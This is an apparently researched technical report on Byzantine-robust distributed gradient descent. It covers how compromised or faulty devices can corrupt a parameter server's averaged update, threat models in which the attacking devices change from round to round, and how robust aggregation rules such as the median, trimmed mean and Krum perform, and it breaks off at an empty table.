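# Byzantine-robust distributed deep learning when the attacking devices change from round to round

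## How a parameter server trains a model across many devices

Distributed learning means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. In a common arrangement, a central machine called the parameter server holds the model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. The other machines hold the data and do most of the arithmetic. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a framework of this kind, which keeps the shared parameters on server machines and the data and workload on others. Researchers call these other machines workers, nodes, clients or agents, and this report uses "devices" for all of them.

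The arrangement suits two different situations. In a data centre, one company owns and controls all the machines and splits the job among them to save time. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) mentions the 16,000 processors that Google reportedly used to train an image classifier in 2012. In federated learning, the data stay on their owners' phones and computers, which do the computing, and the operator controls almost none of these devices. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) says that Google was testing this method on its keyboard app, Gboard.

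### One round of training

A model's loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits a set of data, and training is the search for parameters that make the loss small. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that step many times. With a server and n devices, one repetition, or round, goes like this:

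1. The server sends the current model, x(t), to every device.
2. Each device computes a gradient at x(t) on its own data and sends it back.
3. The server averages the n replies into a single vector, g.
4. The server takes a step, x(t+1) = x(t) − γ·g, and the next round begins.

The number γ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

A model with a single parameter x illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the goal is for x to equal the average of some data values z, and let the loss for one value be ½(x − z)². The gradient is then x − z. If the data average 4 and x is 5, the average gradient is 1, and with γ = 0.1 the server moves x to 4.9. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after fifty rounds x is about 0.005 away from 4. If γ were above 2, x would end each round further from 4 than it started.

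The scheme is synchronous. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) describes all devices as computing their gradients at the same x(t) before the server updates anything. If a device sends nothing, the server substitutes a value for the missing gradient instead of waiting. Blanchard and colleagues analyse a version in which this value is a vector of zeros. Chen and colleagues allow any value and count the silent device as faulty.

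### Why honest devices disagree

In practice, honest devices send different replies because each one estimates the gradient from a random sample of data, and the devices may hold different data. If every device computed the exact gradient on the same data, all honest replies would be identical and the server could easily detect any that differed.

One is sampling. A device with a large dataset rarely goes through all of it in every round. It draws a random batch and computes the gradient on that alone, which gives a stochastic gradient; the whole procedure then carries the name stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The standard assumption, in the form used by Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, is that the stochastic gradient gᵢ(x) of device i is right on average, so that E[gᵢ(x)] = ∇fᵢ(x), where fᵢ is the device's expected loss on its own kind of data. Its squared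 distance from that true gradient also has a bounded mean:

E‖gᵢ(x) − ∇fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ σ²

The quantity σ² is the gradient noise. Suppose a device holds the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, again with the model at x = 5. Its full gradient is 1. If it draws one value at random instead, it sends 4, 2, 0 or −2, with a variance of 5. The −2 has the wrong sign, so one time in four this honest device sends a gradient that would move the model in the wrong direction.

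As Blanchard and colleagues note, averaging over a batch divides the standard deviation of a device's gradient estimate by the square root of the batch size, but larger batches take more computation. The server averages the devices' replies in large part because this reduces the variance further. The mean of n independent replies, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n, so averaging ten replies with variance 5 gives a variance of 0.5.

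The other reason is that devices hold different data. People type different things into their phones. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, split the training data into M subsets, write F for the sum of the subset losses, and assume a bound β² on the heterogeneity:

‖∇fᵢ(x) − (1/M)∇F(x)‖² ≤ β², for every subset i and every model x

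No subset's gradient lies further than β from the average gradient. Suppose half of the devices hold data that average 2 and the other half hold data that average 6. At x = 5, their full gradients are 3 and −1. The average is 1 and each group is 2 away from it, so β² is 4. The gradients differ even though this example involves no sampling. They differ even at the best possible model, x = 4, where they are 2 and −2.

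Assuming a fixed β² is convenient, but Ruan and colleagues point out that the assumption fails for simple least-squares regression. For example, if one device has the loss ½x² and another has (3/2)x², their gradients are x and 3x, and the gap between them grows without limit as x moves away from zero. Ruan and colleagues therefore let the average squared gap be as large as G² + B²‖∇f‖², where f is the average loss of the honest devices. Setting B = 0 gives a fixed bound again, but on the average squared gap across devices instead of the worst device's.

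If honest replies differ only because of noise, the expected squared distance between two of them is at most 2σ², which is 10 in the example with four data values. If they differ only because of heterogeneity, the squared distance is at most 4β², as Li, Xiao and Skoglund calculate, and the two groups of devices above reach that limit, which is 16. A false message within this spread does not look unusual.

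Over many rounds, however, the noise in any one device's replies averages out, because it is fresh each time. The effect of heterogeneity remains, because a device whose data average 6 sends replies that are skewed in the same direction in every round.

### Byzantine devices and the usual assumptions

A Byzantine device is one that may send the server any message in a given round, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from distributed computing, and *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) traces it to 1982 work by Lamport and colleagues.

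Researchers attribute Byzantine behavior to both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Blanchard and colleagues list crashes, computation errors, stalled processes and biases in how data samples reach the machines. The conference version of their paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), adds software bugs, network asynchrony and attackers who want to compromise the whole system. Li, Xiao and Skoglund consider malicious firmware and backdoors, which an attacker can plant through the hardware or software supply chain before the system is deployed. Chen and colleagues observe that in federated learning, outsiders can easily reprogram the owners' devices and take them over. In *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li warn that anyone who crowdsources data collection has to tolerate some participants who send corrupted or malicious data.

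One definition can cover both a crashed process and a deliberate attacker because researchers prove guarantees for the worst case, in which a faulty device can send any message. Those guarantees also hold when a broken machine sends garbled output. This approach requires researchers to assume a very powerful attacker, and their assumptions about that attacker are fairly uniform across the field.

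Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy, and suggest replicating it so that it is not a single point of failure. In *Genuinely distributed Byzantine machine learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues aim to do without a trusted server, and note that earlier methods for tolerating Byzantine devices all required one.

The attackers work together and know everything about the system. For Chen and colleagues, this includes the number of devices, all of the data, the programs that the devices and the server run, and even the random bits that the server generates. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* adds every message between the server and the honest devices. The only restriction Chen and colleagues impose is that attackers can change what a device sends but not the data stored on it. Few real attackers would know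 this much, so a method that fails under these assumptions may still do well in practice.

Fewer than half of the devices are Byzantine. Alistarh and colleagues and many others write this requirement as α < 1/2, where α is the Byzantine fraction. Suppose that five of ten devices reply 1 and the other five reply −1. Either group could be the Byzantine one. A deterministic server receives the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which cannot be close to both 1 and −1. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove that no deterministic algorithm works once half or more of the devices are Byzantine.

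The tolerable fraction of attacking devices is at most one half, and Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that it falls below one half when devices hold different data, under the looser model of heterogeneity with both G and B. Papers also commonly assume that the server has the value of α or an upper limit on it. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from records of past failures.

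Because the data on a Byzantine device may be worthless, Ruan and colleagues aim for a model with a low average loss across the honest devices, rather than across all devices.

### How one device defeats the average

The one-parameter model is again at x = 5, with ten devices whose data all average 4. Nine of them compute the full gradient and send 1. The tenth sends −109. The replies add up to 9 − 109 = −100, so their mean is −10. The server's step moves the model to 5 − 0.1·(−10) = 6, when it would have moved to 4.9 if the tenth device had also sent 1.

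An attacker can set the mean to any value U by sending n·U minus the sum of the honest replies, which in this case is 10·(−10) − 9 = −109. In the next round, with the model at 6, honest devices send 2, and the attacker gets the same mean by sending −118. Adding more honest devices does not prevent the attack. With 999 of them sending 1, a single message of −10,999 still makes the mean −10. An attacker who cannot see the other replies cannot set the mean to exactly U, but can still ruin the model with any sufficiently large number.

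Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version. Let the server combine the messages V₁, …, Vₙ by any weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ in which no weight is zero. If device n is Byzantine, it can send

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the sum is then exactly U, whatever vector U the attacker has picked. So no linear combination of the messages tolerates even one Byzantine device. The plain average is the case in which every weight is 1/n, and Blanchard and colleagues note that most SGD-based learning algorithms of the time used it. A small weight for a doubtful device is no protection, since the attacker only has to send a proportionately larger message. Nor does it help to average a randomly chosen subset of the replies, Chen and colleagues add, because their attacker knows the server's random choices too.

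The usual remedy is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule such as the median. An aggregation rule is any function the server uses to turn a round's messages into one update. If nine devices reply 1 and one replies −109, the median is 1, and the false reply is easy to spot. An attacker can avoid detection within a round by sending a value that an honest device could also send. For example, if honest devices reply 4, 2, 0 or −2 depending on the sample they drew, a Byzantine device can reply −2 in every round without its message looking wrong in any single round.

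The value 7 looks wrong only when a device sends it over many rounds. An honest device with those data would not draw it a hundred times in a row, so a server that kept a record for each device would soon have reason to suspect this one. Blanchard and colleagues make a related point in their proof, where they note that the server could cancel the attack by setting the Byzantine device's weight to zero if it could detect which device that is. Such a record is useful only if the same device is Byzantine throughout training. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) assumes that the set of Byzantine devices stays fixed, while Chen and colleagues let the attacker take over a different set in each round.

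## Stating which devices may be Byzantine in each round

Write B(t) for the set of devices that are Byzantine in round t. The Byzantine fraction α limits the size of this set and nothing else. With ten devices and α = 0.2, fifty rounds can contain a hundred false messages. Two devices may have sent fifty each, or all ten may have sent ten each, and a server that keeps records is much better placed in the first case. How B(t) may change from round to round is therefore a separate assumption, and there are five main versions of it:

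- Fixed identities: B(t) is the same set in every round.
- Identities fixed within windows: training runs in blocks of W rounds, and B(t) can change only between one block and the next.
- A limited number of changes: B(t) can change at any time, but at most C times in T rounds.
- Random identities: chance draws a new B(t) in each round, independently of earlier rounds.
- Chosen identities: an attacker picks B(t) anew in each round.

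An attacker who may pick any set of devices can pick the same set every round or pick one at random, so a guarantee that holds when the attacker chooses the identities also covers the other four cases. A guarantee for random identities covers less. If two of ten devices are Byzantine, there are 45 possible pairs, and a random draw repeats the previous pair about once in 45 rounds. A result averaged over such draws is therefore little evidence about a run in which the same pair attacks in every round.

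The goal of training also depends on whether the Byzantine devices change. Ruan and colleagues aim for a low average loss across the honest devices, which is a clear goal if the same devices stay honest. If every device is honest in some rounds and Byzantine in others, there is no fixed group of honest devices to average over. Li, Xiao and Skoglund instead minimise the loss over all of the data.

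### Sets that stay the same for a time

Karimireddy and colleagues define the problem with a fixed set of Byzantine devices. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) fixes the set less explicitly, in a theorem that refers to a single set of good machines with no round index.

A fixed Byzantine set can include devices that fail only occasionally, because a Byzantine device may send anything, including correct gradients. Suppose that two of 100 devices fail in each round, always from the same ten unreliable machines. One can describe this as a changing set with α = 0.02 or as a fixed set with α = 0.1, and the fixed description allows the use of any method designed for fixed identities. The fixed description stops working once half of all devices have failed at least once.

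Windows come from SafeguardSGD, an algorithm by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that judges each device on its record over a window of rounds. One version clears the list of suspects when a window ends. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) point out in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that such an algorithm can withstand a change of identities between windows. They put the window's length on the order of T^(5/8) rounds, or about 316 when T is 10,000, ignoring constants. They also object that nothing makes identities change only between windows. The objection seems right, since an attacker who knows the algorithm knows when the windows end.

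Dorfman and colleagues allow identities to change at any moment but limit the number of changes. If the number of changes over T rounds is on the order of √T, or about 100 in 10,000 rounds, their method keeps nearly the same asymptotic convergence rate as with fixed identities. They credit Allen-Zhu and colleagues with the name "ID relabeling" for changing identities.

In their method, a device may compute many gradients at the same model within one round, and it can turn Byzantine partway through, for example when some of the samples it draws contain poisoned data. The limit on changes in their theorem applies only to rounds with such a mid-round switch. Switches between rounds do not count toward it, because the server builds each update from that round's computations alone.

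### Sets that chance draws

Li, Xiao and Skoglund assume that the identities of the devices are random and independent across rounds. Their proof shows exactly which draw they have in mind. With N devices, the probability that a given device is honest is 1 − α, and the probability that two given devices are both honest is

(1 − α)(N − Nα − 1)/(N − 1)

These probabilities apply when exactly αN devices are drawn at random, with every set of that size equally likely. For ten devices and α = 0.2, the second probability is 0.8 · 7/9, or about 0.62. It would be 0.64 if each device became Byzantine independently of the others. So Byzantine status is independent between rounds but not between devices in the same round.

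Drawing exactly three Byzantine devices out of ten in each round guarantees an honest majority. If each device instead becomes Byzantine independently with probability 0.3, the average is still three, but in about 15 percent of rounds five or more devices are Byzantine and the honest devices lose their majority.

The proof also depends on the draw giving every device the same chance of being honest. The average message of the honest devices then equals, in expectation, the average that all N devices would have sent, so no device's data count for less over the long run.

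Dorfman and colleagues chose the Byzantine devices at random in two ways in their experiments. In one, they drew a new Byzantine set of constant size every K rounds, so K = 1 would give a new random set each round and a very large K gives a fixed set. In the other, each device could become Byzantine with probability p in any round and then stayed so for D rounds, with a limit on the share of devices that could be Byzantine at once. They set that limit as high as 18 of 25 devices in some runs, so Byzantine devices could temporarily be in the majority. With p = 0.01 and D = 10, about a tenth of the devices would be Byzantine in a typical round. This is a plausible model of machines that crash and take time to repair, and the Byzantine set is neither fixed nor independent from round to round.

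### Sets that an attacker picks

An attacker that chooses B(t) can bias the model even if the server discards every false message. Suppose again that five devices hold data that average 2 and five hold data that average 6, so that the right model is x = 4. If the attacker can take over two devices per round, it can always take them from the group that averages 6, rotating among its five members. The eight honest devices then hold data that average 3.5, so the server trains the model towards 3.5. If the two devices were chosen at random, the honest average would vary around 4.

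*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an attacker that knows which device computes which gradients and corrupts the devices whose corruption will do the most damage.

The attacker can pick which devices to control before or after the honest devices have computed their gradients. Suppose ten devices all hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the model is at x = 5. Each device draws one value, and their honest gradients are 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, −2, −2 and −2. The mean and median are both 1, which is also the exact gradient. An attacker who picks two devices after seeing these gradients can choose two that were about to send 4 and make them send −2 instead. The mean falls to −0.2 and the median to −1, so under either rule the model moves the wrong way, although every message is one that an honest device could have sent. An attacker who picked earlier might have chosen two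 devices whose gradients were already −2, and making them send −2 would have changed nothing.

The timing of the attacker's choice also affects proofs, which usually assume that honest gradients are unbiased. The gradients remain unbiased if the attacker commits to B(t) before the devices draw their samples. If it chooses B(t) afterwards, it can remove the honest gradients that hinder it most, which biases the rest. In the example, the eight remaining honest gradients have a mean of 0.25.

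A more common assumption is that attackers see the honest devices' gradients before they write their own messages, but cannot use them to decide which devices to control. Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, give Byzantine devices access to the honest devices' computations, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues let false messages depend on the gradients of the current round.

Chen, Su and Xu let the attacker choose a different set of devices in each round. In their setting, it makes no difference whether the attacker chooses before or after the devices compute their gradients. The devices use all of their local data, and the attacker knows all of the data and every program, so it can work out each honest gradient in advance. When devices sample their data at random, the order matters. Choosing afterwards seems most realistic for an attacker on the network, who can read messages on their way to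 the server and overwrite a limited number of them.

Researchers in cryptography and distributed computing call an attacker who moves between machines a mobile adversary. The idea goes back to *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), in which Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung studied an attacker that spreads through a network like a virus while operators clean up infected machines. The attacker controls only a limited share of the machines at any one time, but may eventually have controlled every one of them. Later work on proactive secret sharing, such as Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung (1995), defends against an attacker who steals pieces of a secret from one machine after another. The machines replace their pieces at regular intervals, so pieces from different periods cannot be combined.

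The danger in that work comes from what the attacker accumulates, whereas in distributed learning it is the server that benefits from accumulating evidence about which devices are Byzantine. That evidence becomes outdated when the attacker switches to other devices.

### What each paper assumes

The table quotes the papers' assumptions where they are short enough, and paraphrases them otherwise. It includes two further works. In *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), several devices compute the same gradients so that the server can remove false ones. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated computation with a robust aggregation rule.

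| Work | B(t) over time | Who picks B(t) | What the attackers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Su and Xu (2017) | "can change between communication rounds" | The attacker | All data, all programs, the server's random bits |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) | No rule; the guarantee covers any s devices | No rule; chance in the experiments | All data, the training algorithm, the defences |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2020) | One fixed set | No rule | All gradients up to and including the current round |
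| Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) | "remains fixed throughout the optimization process" | No rule | The honest devices' computations |
| Dorfman and colleagues (2024) | Can change between or within rounds; a limit on changes within rounds | No rule; chance in the experiments | No limit given |
| Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) | "random and independent across iterations" | Chance | No limit given |
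| Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) | "may remain fixed or vary across training iterations" | No rule | No limit given |

A paper can sometimes safely omit a rule for which devices may be Byzantine in each round. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues require the server to recover the exact sum of the gradients whenever at most s messages in a round are false. Their definition involves only one round, so it does not matter which devices sent false messages in the previous round.

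Li, Allouah and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, no longer assume that the attacking devices are chosen at random. Instead, the server randomly shuffles the computing tasks among the devices in every round. This randomness is safer to rely on because the server's operator controls it. However, an attacker who could see the shuffle before choosing devices could still target particular tasks.

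### The claim that non-persistent identities are the strongest case

Li, Xiao and Skoglund assume that the identities of the Byzantine devices are random and independent across rounds, and therefore non-persistent. They argue that if the identities persisted, a server might gather enough evidence over many rounds to work out which devices are Byzantine. They therefore conclude that "the non-persistent case represents the strongest form of Byzantine attacks".

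The argument compares persistent identities with non-persistent ones only in terms of what the server can learn. It does not compare random identities with chosen ones, although both are non-persistent. Its conclusion therefore covers a wide class of attacks, while the theorem that follows covers only one of them, in which identities are drawn uniformly at random. Even if the ranking is correct, the wording does not support the summary "random identities are the worst case".

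Li, Xiao and Skoglund list malicious firmware planted before deployment as one cause of Byzantine behaviour. This also fits poorly with the idea that the Byzantine devices are random in each round, because the same devices stay compromised. Their identities would look random only if the attacker had planted the firmware very widely and activated it in a few devices at a time.

The paper cites *DRACO* for the assumption that identities are random and independent, but *DRACO* selects Byzantine devices at random only in its experiments. In each round, Chen, Wang and colleagues randomly selected one, three or five of 45 devices to send false gradients. Their theory also covers identities that are not random, because it allows any s of the devices to be Byzantine. The citation therefore supports random identities as a way to run a test.

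Chen, Wang and colleagues consider "the strongest possible adversaries", which may be where some of the wording comes from. They mean attackers that have unlimited computing power, know the whole dataset, the training algorithm and the defences, and can work together. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead use "strongest" to compare the Byzantine fault model as a whole with milder models of failure. An attacker can therefore be the strongest in one paper's sense and fairly weak in another's. Examples are an all-knowing attacker that has to use the same two devices throughout and a simple fault that occurs at random.

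### What a threat model has to record

Someone who states a threat model, or compares two defences, needs answers to the following questions.

1. What is α, and does the server know it? The value may be a limit that holds in every round or only an average, and the coin-tossing example shows how far these can differ. Li, Xiao and Skoglund's server knows α. Dorfman and colleagues describe a version of their method that does not need it, though that version still needs a bound on the gradient noise.
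2. Who picks B(t)? The answer may be chance, an attacker, or nobody in particular, as when old machines break down. If it is chance, the exact draw belongs in the statement.
3. When does the choice happen? An attacker may commit to a set before the honest devices draw their samples, or wait until it has seen their gradients. If the server also makes random choices, such as who computes what, the statement should place these in the same order of events.
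4. How often may B(t) change? The statement needs a unit, because a limit on changes between rounds differs from a limit on changes within them. It is also worth stating how many different devices may be Byzantine at least once, since a small number allows the use of methods for fixed identities.
5. What do the attackers see? "Omniscient" is too vague. One of the two codes in *DRACO* finds false messages with the help of a random vector that the server draws. An attacker who knew this vector in advance could add an error at right angles to it, and the check would miss it. Chen, Su and Xu's attackers would know the vector, because they know the server's random bits. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not include such knowledge in their list.

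When identities change, the threat model also needs to specify the condition of a device after the attacker leaves it. Chen, Su and Xu assume that attackers cannot alter stored data, but add that their results would still hold if data were damaged on at most q different machines over the whole run, where q is also the limit on Byzantine machines per round. Without some such limit, an attacker who took over two of ten devices per round could ruin all of the data in five rounds. Dorfman and colleagues point to a similar effect in methods that average a device's gradients over time, where an honest device's average can still contain false gradients from rounds when it was Byzantine.

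A complete statement can be short. For example, in each of 10,000 rounds, an attacker controls at most 20 of 100 devices, and the server knows this limit. The attacker picks them before any device draws a sample, and may pick a new set each round. It knows all the data and sees the honest messages before it sends its own, but it does not know the server's random bits. A device that the attacker releases has undamaged data and sends honest gradients from the next round on.

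## Choosing an aggregation rule for a single round

A memoryless aggregation rule uses only the current round's messages and ignores which device sent each one, so a server can use the same rule whether the Byzantine devices change or stay the same. Most well-known robust rules are memoryless. They limit the damage an attacker can do in a round, but the limit depends on how much the honest devices disagree.

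### Four rules that need no memory

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the messages of one round, each a vector with one entry per model parameter. Let q be the server's assumed number of Byzantine devices.

- Coordinate-wise median: for each entry j separately, the server takes the median of [x₁]ⱼ, …, [xₙ]ⱼ.
- Trimmed mean: for each entry separately, the server drops the q largest and the q smallest values and averages the other n − 2q.
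- Geometric median: the server finds the vector v that minimises the total distance to the messages, ‖v − x₁‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖.
- Krum: the server gives each message a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to the n − q − 2 other messages closest to it. The message with the lowest score becomes the update.

Suppose five devices each send a gradient with two entries, and q = 1. The four honest devices send (1, 3), (2, 0), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and their average is (3, 2). The Byzantine device sends (−20, 30).

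In the first entry, the sorted values are −20, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The median is 2, and the trimmed mean is the average of 1, 2 and 4, or 2.33. In the second entry, the values are 0, 2, 3, 3 and 30. The median is 3, and the trimmed mean is the average of 2, 3 and 3, or 2.67. So the coordinate-wise median is (2, 3), which no device sent, and the trimmed mean is (2.33, 2.67).

Krum scores each message by summing its squared distances to the two nearest messages. The message (4, 3) has the lowest score, 2 + 9 = 11.

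The table gives each rule's output and its squared distance from the honest average. It also covers a second attack, in which the Byzantine device copies the honest message (1, 3).

| Rule | Output if the false message is (−20, 30) | Squared error | Output if the false message is (1, 3) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1.6, 7.6) | 52.5 | (2.6, 2.2) | 0.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 3) | 2 | (2, 3) | 2 |
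| Trimmed mean | (2.33, 2.67) | 0.89 | (2.33, 2.67) | 0.89 |
| Geometric median | (2.82, 2.65) | 0.46 | (2.28, 2.42) | 0.70 |
| Krum | (4, 3) | 2 | (1, 3) | 5 |

An attacker gains nothing here by exaggerating, because the median, the trimmed mean and Krum would give the same outputs if the false message were (−2000, 3000). The copy does as much damage as the extreme message to the median and the trimmed mean, and more to the other two robust rules. Krum picks (1, 3) because the two identical messages are at distance zero from each other. No honest message is further from the honest average than (1, 3). The plain average does better against the copy than any of the robust rules.

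### A common guarantee

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, bring these rules under one definition. Let h be the average of the honest messages. A rule meets the definition if, whatever the Byzantine devices send,

‖output − h‖² ≤ C²(α) · (the largest ‖xᵢ − h‖² among the honest messages)

The constant C²(α) depends on the rule and on the Byzantine fraction, and smaller is better. The false messages do not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so an attacker cannot loosen it by sending larger numbers. In the example, the largest squared deviation of an honest message is 5. The trimmed mean has C² = 0.89 when one device in five is Byzantine, so the bound allows a squared error of up to 4.4, and the actual error was 0.89.

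Li, Xiao and Skoglund use the same definition and reproduce the constants Dong and colleagues derived. The constants for trimmed mean and Krum are for the case where q is exactly the number of Byzantine devices.

| Rule | C²(α) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)² | 0.89 | 12 |
| Geometric median | [2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)]² | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 2[1 + √((1 − α)/(1 − 2α))]² | 9.3 | 15 |

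The Krum row needs a correction. The proof assumes that the squared distance between two honest messages is at most twice the largest squared deviation, but the factor can be four, as it is for the gradients of 3 and −1 in the earlier example. With that step corrected, the proof supports values of only about 19 and 30 in that row.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists better replacements, which are constants that Allouah and colleagues proved. These constants multiply the average squared deviation of the honest messages instead of the largest. The average is never more than the largest, so the constants are also valid values of C². For a close variant of Krum, the constant is 6(1 − α)/(1 − 2α), which is 8 at α = 0.2 and 18 at α = 0.4. So 9.3 looks safe at α = 0.2, but at α = 0.4 it would be wiser to use 18 than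 15.

The table omits the coordinate-wise median because its constant in Dong and colleagues depends on the numbers of devices and parameters, and the proof contains the same slip. For 100 devices and a large model, the printed formula gives 250 at α = 0.2. The constant from Allouah and colleagues depends on neither number and equals the geometric median's, 7.1 and 36.

For the trimmed mean, the figures in the table are valid but loose. In any one entry, q false values can raise the output no higher than the average of the honest values left after removing the q smallest. The squared error is therefore at most α/(1 − 2α) times the average squared deviation, a factor of 0.33 at α = 0.2 and 2 at α = 0.4.

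No rule can improve on that factor. Suppose that eight of ten devices send 1, two send 0, and the server assumes two attackers. If the two zeros are false, the honest devices agree perfectly and the guarantee requires an output of exactly 1. The server receives the same ten numbers if two of the ones are false instead, so it must output 1 in that case too. The honest average is then 0.75, and the squared error is 0.0625, which is one third of the honest messages' average squared deviation of 0.1875.

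The constants are upper bounds from proofs, and they differ between rules partly because some proofs are tighter than others. This makes them a poor basis for choosing between, say, Krum and the geometric median at a given α. Every bound rises steeply as α approaches one half.

A server can also process the messages before it applies a rule. In nearest-neighbour mixing, which Chen, Zhang and Huang take from Allouah and colleagues, the server replaces each message with the average of the n − q messages nearest to it, including itself. If a rule has the constant κ, mixing followed by that rule has a constant of at most 8α(κ + 1)/(1 − α). For Krum, this lowers the proven value from 6.3 to about 3.1 at α = 0.05 but raises it from 8 to 18 at α = 0.2. The proven benefit is therefore limited to small Byzantine fractions.

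### The error grows with honest disagreement

If all honest devices send the same vector, the right-hand side of the guarantee is zero and the server recovers that vector exactly. When their vectors differ widely, even a rule with a small C² can have a large error.

In the earlier example, five devices have a gradient of 3 and five have a gradient of −1, so the average is 1. Suppose an attacker takes over two of the devices that would have sent 3 and makes them send −1. The server then receives seven messages of −1 and three of 3. With q = 2, the trimmed mean averages five values of −1 and one of 3, which gives −0.33. The median is −1. Both rules move the model in the wrong direction, while the plain average, 0.2, still has the right sign.

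Such an error can persist indefinitely. Dong and colleagues describe three devices, one of them Byzantine. The best model for one honest device is 1 and for the other is −1, so the best compromise is 0. Training starts at 1, where the first honest device proposes no change. The Byzantine device repeats that device's message in every round. Two of the three messages are then identical, so the geometric median equals them and the model stays at 1.

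Li, Xiao and Skoglund found the same weakness in an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network with 100 devices, 20 of which sent their gradients with the sign reversed. The coordinate-wise median did better than the plain average when each device had a random mix of digits, but worse when each device had images of only one digit.

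The plain average fails badly only against attackers who send large false messages. If attackers reverse the sign of a gradient without enlarging it, the average over 80 honest and 20 reversed gradients is about 0.6 times the honest gradient, which still points in the right direction.

In a label poisoning attack, the attacker changes the labels of the training data on some devices, which then compute their gradients correctly from the changed data. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the plain average tolerates this attack better than state-of-the-art robust rules if the devices' data differ enough. This does not contradict the case for robust rules against Byzantine attackers, which are much stronger, but it does mean that the choice of rule should depend on the threat model.

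A server operator can also reduce the disagreement itself. Larger batches reduce gradient noise but not heterogeneity, so Li, Xiao and Skoglund give the same data to several devices. Reducing disagreement is especially important because small errors can build up over many rounds.

### Failures with no attacker present

Karimireddy and colleagues show that robust rules can also go wrong when every device is honest and draws from the same data. In their simplest example, an odd number of devices each send 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. The median and Krum can return only 1 or −1, so they are always off by 1, however many devices there are. With 101 devices, the plain average is typically within about 0.1 of 0, while the median is still off by 1. This error does not violate the guarantee, because the honest messages are also about 1 away from their average.

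The trimmed mean works well in this example. If 51 devices send 1, 50 send −1 and the server trims 20 values from each end, 31 ones and 30 minus ones remain, and their average is about 0.02.

Skewed data also bias the trimmed mean. Karimireddy and colleagues consider values with the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, where most values are close to 1 and a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5, the median is about 1.26, and trimming a fifth of the values from each end gives about 1.30. Both rules fall short of the mean even with infinitely many devices, because they discard the rare large values that raise it.

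In training, a gap like this changes where the model settles. At the best model the average gradient is zero, but with the same skew the median gradient would be about −0.24, so the server would step away from that model. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that on some simple convex problems (with a single valley in the loss), the coordinate-wise median, geometric median and Krum fail to reach the optimum that ordinary SGD reaches, for any number of devices.

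They also tested an imbalanced version of MNIST, in which half of the data belong to one digit class, a quarter to a second, and so on. Gradients from the same class are much closer to each other than gradients from different classes, so the median, the geometric median and Krum kept selecting gradients from the two most common classes, and the model learned only those two. The other eight classes made up about a quarter of the data, and a rule built to withstand a minority of false messages cannot distinguish their gradients from those of a minority of attackers.

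Karimireddy and colleagues advise caution when using median-based rules and Krum with small batches, imbalanced data or language tasks, where gradients tend to form clusters or have extreme values. For standard image recognition with large batches, they consider the noise close enough to a bell curve for these rules to suffice.

### How many attackers to assume

Trimmed mean and Krum need a value for q, the assumed number of Byzantine devices, but the true number, b, is rarely known. If q is too low, the guarantee can disappear. For example, if the server trims one value from each end and two attackers send huge positive numbers, one of those numbers survives, and the attackers can use it to move the average as far as they like. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that when q < b, training can diverge on some problems for any starting point and any constant learning rate.

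If q is too high, the server discards more information from honest devices than necessary. For q ≥ b, the best constant any rule can achieve is provably proportional to q/(n − b − q). With 16 devices and four attackers, this ratio is 0.5 at q = 4 and 1.4 at q = 7. With no attackers, it is 0 at q = 0 and 0.78 at q = 7.

They tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 devices. Each device took many training steps on its own data before sending an updated model to the server. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives the percentage of images the trained model classified correctly for four values of q.

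| Assumed number q | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
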